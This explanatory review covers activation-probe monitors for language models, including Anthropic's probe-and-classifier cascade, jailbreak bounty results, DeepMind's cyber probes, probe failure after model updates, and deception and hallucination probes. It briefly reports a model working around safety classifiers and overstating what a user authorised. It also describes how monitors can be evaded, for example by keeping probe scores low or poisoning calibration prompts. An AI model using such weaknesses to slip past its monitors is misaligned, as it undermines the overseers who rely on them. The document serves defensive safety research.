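If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are correct, because they were low during the harmless opening and high when the harm appeared. Equal weights would still penalise the probe heavily for the low opening scores, while softmax weights almost ignore them. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the third position is a false alarm, and softmax weights penalise it roughly three times as much as equal weights would. The heavier penalty suits a live monitor, since a single alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

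The loss still penalizes the probe if it gives every token of a harmful exchange a low score. If all three positions score −4, their weights are equal and the loss is 4.02, so training pushes the probe to raise its score on at least one of them.

In tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than two loss functions that used the highest score so far in the exchange.

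### The computing cost of a probe

A linear probe performs about one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so a probe that reads a vector of length d at each of L layers needs about 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they describe as having 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A probe on all layers would then need about 377,000 operations per token. They compare this with running Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, as a separate classifier, which would need about 8 billion operations per token at roughly two per parameter.

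The dimensions they use for the larger model are wrong. *Gemma explained*, a Google guide to the model (Ji, 2025), lists 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. The number 4,096 appears there as the combined width of a layer's attention queries, not as the vector length. With the correct dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) supports the figure for the separate classifier. It lists 3.9 billion parameters for the text part of the 4B model, which gives 7.8 billion operations per token. The correction nearly doubles the probe's operation count, so the separate classifier needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, compared with about 21,000 times on the paper's figures. Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 54 billion operations per token. The probe adds about 0.001% to this, which is still negligible, and the separate classifier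 adds about 14%.

An all-layer probe also doesn't need to hold every layer's activations at once. Its score is a sum, so the software can multiply each layer's vector by that layer's weights as soon as the vector is ready, add the result to a running total and let the engine discard the vector.

Cunningham and colleagues ran into the same transfer bottleneck as Goodfire when training their probes, and found it more efficient to recompute activations than to save them. They ran the texts through the model again during training and tested several versions of the probe on each new batch.

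A probe also saves time because, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out, it can produce its score while the main model is still generating. A separate classifier can't start on a new token until the main model has produced it, and then needs at least one pass of its own.

### Reading one layer or all of them

The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so a probe at one well-chosen layer might work as well as a probe that reads every layer. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had sought CBRN information. None of the red-teamers had contributed to the training data.

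The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This made the probes comparable. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe did not flag it at any point.

The probe that read all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently let through more. The number of layers a monitor reads therefore affects how much it catches, even when it reads every token.

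The experiment doesn't show why the all-layer probe did better. Some evidence of harm may be easy to read only at certain layers, but a probe that reads more layers also has more weights and can average out errors peculiar to one layer. The test also used a fixed set of old attacks on one model, so it can't show whether an all-layer probe would keep its advantage against someone trying to evade it.

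The result adds a drawback to some engine optimisations. If the engine skips upper layers during prefill, as SGLang does for DeepSeek V4.1, an all-layer probe lacks those layers' activations for most of a long prompt. The operator would have to accept a weaker probe for the prompt or give up some of the engine's speed.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the all-layer probe with two separate classifiers. The larger was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, which Anthropic had retrained for the task. The other was about a third of its size. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. WildChat consists of general conversation, so a threshold that produces few refusals there can still inconvenience chemists and biologists.

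### Combining the probe with a classifier

The probe and the separate classifiers made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each detector's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. A detector that makes different mistakes is more likely to catch an attack that another one misses. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone.

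The weights for this average were chosen on the same attacks used to test it, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The bias is probably small, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

Running both detectors on everything would bring back most of the original cost. Anthropic's production system is instead a cascade, a chain in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, the retrained Haiku 4.5 classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

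z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For instance, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is −0.6, because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's fairly confident one. The probe's first threshold can be low because crossing it doesn't affect the user, except perhaps through a short delay.

The classifier can't correct the probe's misses, because it never examines an exchange that the probe scores below the threshold. An attacker who can keep the probe's score low therefore evades both detectors. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. The experiments on old attacks can't test that claim, which is one reason the company also paid people to attack the full system.

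### A month on live traffic

Anthropic tested the cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the monitor's decisions on real traffic are logged but don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

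The escalation rate explains most of the saving. Let the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic be 1. An earlier cascade without a probe used the classifier a third of that size as its first stage and escalated about 10% of traffic:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

A probe costs almost nothing, so the new cascade pays only for the second stage:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

The new system uses about one-eighth as much compute, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They compare four systems, setting the compute used by their version of the original Constitutional Classifiers at 100.

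| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last system takes roughly 1% of the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4. That is small enough for an operator to monitor all traffic without much debate, whereas the first generation's 23.7% was a serious burden.

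The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper on the first generation, and Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of that system. Starting from 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured these rates at different times and partly on different models, so small differences between them may not be meaningful.

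Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. The deployment provided figures for the system's compute use and refusal rate, but its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges it missed that month.

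### What the red-teaming supports

To estimate how well the system resists attack, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

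Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. In earlier rounds, they found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the original design, two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, and five in 569,000 on the cascade without a probe.

Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the most robust of the four, but one discovery is too few to establish a ranking. Suppose discoveries were random and independent, and the new cascade were as vulnerable as the one without a probe. Then 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 discoveries on average, and the red-teamers would find one or none about 48% of the time. At the original system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The rounds also differed in the model under attack,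 some of the questions and the rewards. The results support the more modest conclusion that Anthropic cut the computation required about eightfold without an obvious loss of security.

The absence of a universal jailbreak calls for similar caution, because a bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend. In the programme for the cascade without a probe, no single attack answered all eight questions in enough detail either. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

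Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, regardless of the detectors' accuracy. They therefore recommend testing the whole path from the request to the refusal.

### From weapons to cyber misuse

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* scores every token of every exchange on the monitored service. It covers only one family of misuse, help with CBRN weapons. Adding another probe takes almost no computation, but Anthropic needs examples, labels and a policy for each new kind of failure.

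During 2026, Anthropic extended the method to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was introducing probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time, alongside its new model Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News put the number of new cyber probes at six. At that stage the probes detected misuse, and Anthropic said that it might also block traffic it identified as malicious. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April, describes probes that monitored three categories of cyber use while Anthropic restricted the model to vetted partners. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

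By July, the cyber safeguards had the same structure as the CBRN cascade. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a separate classifier. Together, the two determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

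Cybersecurity is harder for a probe to judge than weapons, because attackers and defenders often do the same work. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps developers fix their own programs, but the safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. An exchange can therefore be about hacking and still be acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a first-stage probe that escalates whatever it flags as cyber-related, which leaves much of the judgement about what is acceptable to the second stage.

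That division of labour still produces false alarms. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5, because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. A false alarm therefore does less harm to the user, which makes a low threshold easier to justify. In Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's safeguards scored at the top of the scale for recall, though the company still describes jailbreaking them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

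Both cascades screen for misuse by users. For misbehaviour by the model itself, the September system card instead describes an offline monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8. That monitor found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or overstated what a user had authorised. The card doesn't describe a probe that blocks such behaviour at the token where it begins.

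## Probes on traffic and models they were not trained on

Anthropic's probes score every token of every exchange, but each probe was trained on a fixed set of examples and on the activations of one version of a model. Users send prompts that differ from those examples, and the developer eventually replaces the model. Both changes are distribution shifts, meaning that the data a probe scores in use differs from its training data. A probe produces scores even after such a shift, so it can cover all traffic and still miss most of the kinds of failure it detected in the laboratory.

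### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, documents such a loss in detail. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to detect user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read one layer, halfway through the model.

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens each), 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The tests covered more kinds of prompts than the training set did.

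| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks, benign questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks, long ordinary prompts, jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

Even the short ordinary prompts came from different Google products in training and testing. The researchers set the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested only on coding prompts.

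The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to a short request. The ordinary long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers left long prompts out of the main training set because the activations don't fit in the training hardware's memory. Training one probe on them cost 22 times as much.

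### Ten harmful tokens among 100,000

The probes differ mainly in how they combine the scores of single tokens into one score for the prompt. The simplest takes the mean over all n tokens:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The others first pass each activation x through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector y. An attention probe then learns two more vectors. The product v·y is the token's score, and q·y determines how much that score counts:

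f = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

A probe usually has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results. MultiMax, one of Google DeepMind's new designs, drops the weights and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head h:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

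f = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

The weights α come from q·y, as in the attention probe.

In this example, a prompt contains ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 4, and every other token scores −4. The probe's single head gives each harmful token e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of a harmless one. The last column shows a harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens in which one unusual token scores 6 but has the same weight as the others.

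| Method | 10 harmful tokens in 100 | 10 harmful tokens in 100,000 | No harmful tokens, one odd one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.20 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Attention weighting | 3.83 | −3.69 | −4.00 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −3.00 |

The mean has the same weakness as Anthropic's averaged probe. For the long prompt, the mean is −3.9992, almost the same as the score of a harmless prompt.

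Attention weighting works well on the short prompt, where the ten harmful tokens carry 98% of the total weight. In the long prompt they carry only 3.9%, because the 99,990 ordinary tokens together outweigh them. To bring the score up to zero, each harmful token would need about 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Training on short prompts does not push the probe to learn such extreme weights.

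MultiMax doesn't dilute the signal, but a single odd token can trigger a false alarm, and long prompts contain more odd tokens. The rolling mean averages an odd token with its nine neighbours. If the odd token scores 6 and its neighbours total −36, the mean is (6 − 36) / 10 = −3, while a run of harmful tokens keeps its full score.

### Measured error rates

The measurements follow the same pattern. The last column of this table is a weighted average over all the test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

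| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
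| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe detected attacks well in short prompts but missed seven in eight in long prompts. The moving average, an approach from Anthropic's earlier work, caught nearly all the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts and 75% of the benign multi-turn conversations about security.

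The rolling-means probe solves most of the problem without any long training data. Google DeepMind chose it for further experiments, although the evidence doesn't show that it is the best option. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It produced a probe related to MultiMax with a weighted error of 2.53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rolling-means probe. Some of the test sets are also small. Nearly all the published rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which implies 231 test prompts, so the difference between 3.0% for the rolling-means probe and 4.8% for AlphaEvolve's is four prompts.

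Whether a probe matches a language model depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Flash has the lower weighted error in the table, but when the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of that weight and chose new thresholds, the rolling-means probe had the lower error, at 0.88% against 1.32% for Flash. Multi-turn attacks are another shift besides length. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of them, about twice as many as Flash, perhaps because it was trained on only 41.

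The attention-based designs need little memory at run time. An attention probe seems to need every earlier token again whenever a new one arrives, but the researchers show that it can update its score A step by step:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β (vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ), with β = e^(sₙ₊₁) / Zₙ₊₁

Here v is the new token's score, s is its q·y, and Z is the running sum of e^s. The serving software stores two numbers per head, A and log Z. The rolling version also needs the values from the last ten tokens.

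### A cascade with two thresholds

Google DeepMind also combined the rolling-means probe with a language model, Flash. The probe clears prompts that score below a low threshold and raises the alarm on those that score above a high one, and Flash decides the cases in between. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's cascade, which can only clear an exchange or pass it on, this probe can raise the alarm alone.

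The cascade sends fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model and still misses fewer attacks than the model does alone. The share is 8% in the paper's main figure and about 3% in an appendix. Either way, the combination with Flash costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. It can beat Flash because a very high or very low probe score is often right where Flash is wrong, which is also why Anthropic's combination beat its classifier. But the advantage is uncertain, because the error bars of most settings overlap and the researchers compared the settings on the test data itself.

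They name several further limits. The probes read only what users send, not what Gemini answers, and nobody tested whether they could stop an answer partway through. The probes use a single layer, although Anthropic's results suggest that reading all layers works better. The main experiments cover only one kind of misuse, and many results have wide error bars. The techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

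Google has put probes based on these findings into Gemini products. The paper gives no error rates from that deployment.

### New versions of the model

An update to the model would change its activations even if the traffic stayed the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes and ran them on modified copies of the same models. The 2,520 tests covered four kinds of probe, for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse.

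Duan measured the result as AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The modifications included quantisation and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

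| Modification | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (all kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation shifts the vectors, but in these tests it rarely caused a probe to make errors. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 4-bit weights, the separation between harmful and harmless content fell from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations, the largest change for any concept.

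Fine-tuning is far riskier, and the risk depends on what the probe detects. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests of personal-data probes but only 8% of tests of refusal probes. If a company hosts variants that its customers have fine-tuned, a probe that works on the original model may fail on some of them.

After an update, the activations usually still contain the information a probe needs, but a frozen probe fails because it still uses the old direction. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) even reports lower error for probes fitted to the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than for probes fitted to its base version.

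In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes for harmful requests, trained on four base models, to the models' chat versions and to reasoning models trained from the same base. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027. This is partly because a probe that is 30° off still picks up cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation along the new direction. The same probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so a probe's weaknesses can transfer to a new model along with its accuracy.

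Duan may have found larger losses than Tsatsos partly because of where the probes read. Duan's probes read the final token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base and post-trained versions of models and found that they lost little when they read the tokens of the text itself. At the last position, post-training made the information harder to read in four of six model families, even for probes trained on the same version. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on safety probes, and the studies also differ in their models, data and types of update.

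### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC does not measure a probe's performance at a particular threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or the threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts have the same distribution but with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If an update then shifts every score up or down by the same amount, that threshold no longer gives a 1% rate.

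| Effect of the update | False positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Shire and Kim measured changes of about this size. When the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When version 0.2 of the chat model replaced version 0.1, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in both cases.

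The researchers ran 18 such tests on public models of up to 9 billion parameters. The first nine covered updates that mostly turned a base model into its chat version, and false alarms at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly started from a model that already had chat training, which is closer to an ordinary product update. False alarms at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not be the cause of the difference. The halved detection rate is a single case, so it shows that such a loss can happen but not how often.

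Even a small update to a model can make a probe unreliable. After Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for only 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, false alarms at the worst layer rose to 21 times the target. False alarms did not increase steadily with further training, so an operator can't judge the danger from the length of the fine-tuning.

### Long conversations and agent sessions

Activations also change during a conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. *Don't Ask* (2026) follows probes for four states, such as interest and impulsivity, in eight models over ten turns of conversation. The scores drifted most between the first turn and the second. They still separated conversations in which the researchers had instructed the model towards opposite extremes, but after the first turn the separation shrank from 3.2 standard deviations to 2.4 for interest and from 2.5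 to 1.9 for impulsivity. A threshold chosen on opening messages may therefore not suit the rest of a conversation.

Agents' sessions are longer and consist largely of tool output. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for steps in which an agent pursued a hidden task. After each tool call, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

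In the second set, long sessions caused false alarms unless the question specifically mentioned a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know in advance what an agent might do wrong can't always ask such a specific question. The method also runs extra tokens through the model at every step, so it uses more compute than an ordinary probe.

A probe with a high AUC can also have a poor detection rate at the thresholds an operator could use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements in agent sessions. With a false positive rate of 2% per harmless turn, the probe caught 56.8% of the sessions that contained a false statement, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even at these rates, false alarms would be common in long sessions. If errors were independent, a harmless session of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at 2% per turn, and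 a 39% chance at 1%. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, while that model replayed sessions Gemini had produced, so the result doesn't show how well a probe on Gemini's own activations would do.

### Recalibration

The repair that takes the least work after an update is resetting the probe's threshold. The operator keeps a set of benign prompts, runs them through the new model, scores them with the old probe and moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this takes a single pass and no new labels. In Shire and Kim's first group of tests, resetting the threshold brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

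Recalibration doesn't necessarily restore recall. For the Mistral-7B update with the 15% false alarm rate, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after recalibration. The stored prompts must also resemble the real traffic, and nobody outside the monitoring team should be able to change them. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

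If the ranking has also got worse, the operator can try realignment. This means running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe can read them. In one set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 failing probes this way, counting a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose back above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that one common type of map left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons, so the operator still has to check the threshold after realignment.

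*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) extends the idea to different models by translating each model's activations into a shared space. On four source models, a single set of probes in that space had an average AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model. If neither method works, the operator has to train a new probe on labelled examples.

### Noticing a silent loss

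A rise in false alarms is easy to notice because users complain and reviewers fall behind, but a loss of recall produces fewer alarms, which can look like an improvement.

How easily an operator can notice the loss depends on its cause. With the bell curves above and 100,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the probe raises about 1,070 alarms before the update. If the update lowers all scores by 1, the probe raises about 80, and anyone who tracks the number of alarms will see the drop. If the update lowers only the scores of harmful exchanges, and recall again falls from 75% to 37%, the number of alarms falls by less than 4%, to about 1,040. An operator could easily mistake that for ordinary variation in traffic.

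Testing a probe on benign prompts can detect the first kind of loss. Shire and Kim compared two automatic checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. A check based on AUC detected 2% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new false positive rate from the stored benign prompts detected 92% of them, and correctly passed 90% of the cases without such a change.

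The second kind shows up only on harmful examples. An operator can keep a secret set of labelled harmful prompts, which Shire and Kim call canaries, and measure how many the probe still catches. In their experiments, someone with control over an update could reduce detection of one category of harm without triggering either automatic check. Canaries exposed every such case, using 47 to 99 prompts per category, although Shire and Kim added this check after seeing the attacks.

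A set of 100 canaries reveals only large drops in recall. If true recall is 75%, chance alone typically moves the measured value by about four percentage points, so a fall to 37% would be obvious but a fall to 70% could be mistaken for noise. If the operator sends the canaries through the same servers as real traffic, the test also checks for faults outside the probe, such as the probe receiving activations from the wrong layer.

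Testing probes only at each release misses changes made between releases, such as a new quantised copy or a customer's fine-tuned variant. Duan suggests ranking probes by their predicted risk of failure, so that a team with little time can recheck the most fragile ones first.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when developers use a frozen probe's score to train a model, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. It describes refitting the probe during training to keep it informative. Developers also need evidence from outside the probe, such as labelled outputs, to tell whether the behaviour has improved or the probe has stopped detecting it. Canaries can also miss problems, because they measure recall only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to include.

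## Which failures can be recognised from internal states

A probe learns only the property that its labels describe, so a monitor's concept coverage depends on which failures someone can label. A person or a language model can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with a weapon. Labelling a court case as invented requires checking whether it exists, and labelling a lie also requires evidence that the model had the correct answer. Detection gets worse in roughly the same order, partly because of the labels themselves.

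### Harmful topics and high-stakes situations

Monitors that read a model's internal states are best at detecting harmful topics. Anthropic's all-layer probe, for instance, missed about 1.4% of the red-teamers' attacks in a test fairly close to real misuse. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier paper on harmful outputs, reports that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers, held up better against attacks and made different mistakes.

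In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe to detect a broader category of exchanges, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These exchanges need not contain a failure, but a failure in them would do the most damage, so the probe flags them for a more careful monitor to check.

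The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed messages that a word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "trivial". The probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tested it on existing datasets, including medical records and conversations with tool use. GPT-4o labelled these too, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a subset.

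At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probe matched mid-sized language models while using about a millionth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20–40%, at which it catches a much larger share of high-stakes cases. That would put a heavy load on the second stage, whereas Anthropic's weapons probe escalates only 5.5% of all traffic.

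Real traffic would probably be harder than the test. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed the borderline cases, which were those GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale. An operator can recover some accuracy by adding labelled examples from its own traffic. As few as 32 examples from the target data clearly improved the probe.

The best way to combine token scores also differed between detecting high-stakes conversations and detecting cyberattacks. A few harmful tokens can be enough to identify a cyberattack, but whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and designs that use every token detected these conversations best. An operator therefore can't assume that a design that works for one failure will work for another.

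### Invented facts

A language model can write an invented citation as fluently as a real one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and references as the model writes them.

The researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about science, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or citation and marked it as supported or not. Each token got the same label as the detail it belonged to, but some tokens in an unsupported detail may be correct. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The researchers therefore gradually shifted the training loss towards the highest-scoring token in each detail, much as Anthropic's softmax weighting does for a whole exchange.

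On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, takes more compute and reached 0.71. A probe trained together with LoRA adapters reached 0.90, but the adapters can change the model's answers, so the operator would have to either serve the altered model or run the text through it separately.

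These scores measure agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong. When the researchers planted known errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If 200 of 1,000 details were invented, a labeller with these error rates would mark about 288 as invented, of which only about 161 would actually be invented. A human checker agreed with the system on 84% of a sample of 50.

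The prompts also asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages invention more than most real questions do. But the probe also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although its training covered only invented details. This suggests it detects something more general than a style of fake citation, perhaps the model's uncertainty.

A monitor can read internal states before or after the model answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes between predicting from the prompt whether the model will invent an answer and judging the answer once the model has processed it. An early warning gives the system time to look the answer up, while a later reading lets the monitor use the answer itself as well as the prompt.

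### Deception

Researchers usually call a model's false statement a lie, rather than an honest mistake, only if the model "believes" the opposite. They infer this belief from the model's behaviour, for example from a correct answer to the same question under a neutral prompt.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). It trained the probe on statements that a model processed while instructed to be honest or to deceive, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false positive rate.

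*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), repeated the work and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. The paper described averaging the scores within each answer and setting the threshold so that 1% of harmless answers exceeded it. The code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the harmless answers, which gives long answers more weight. With the threshold set as described, recall on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

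Later benchmarks cover more kinds of lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses several kinds from Liars' Bench (2025) to test whether a probe recognises lying in general. In one, a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it claims the opposite of its established self-description. Liars' Bench reports that detectors performed near chance in many settings.

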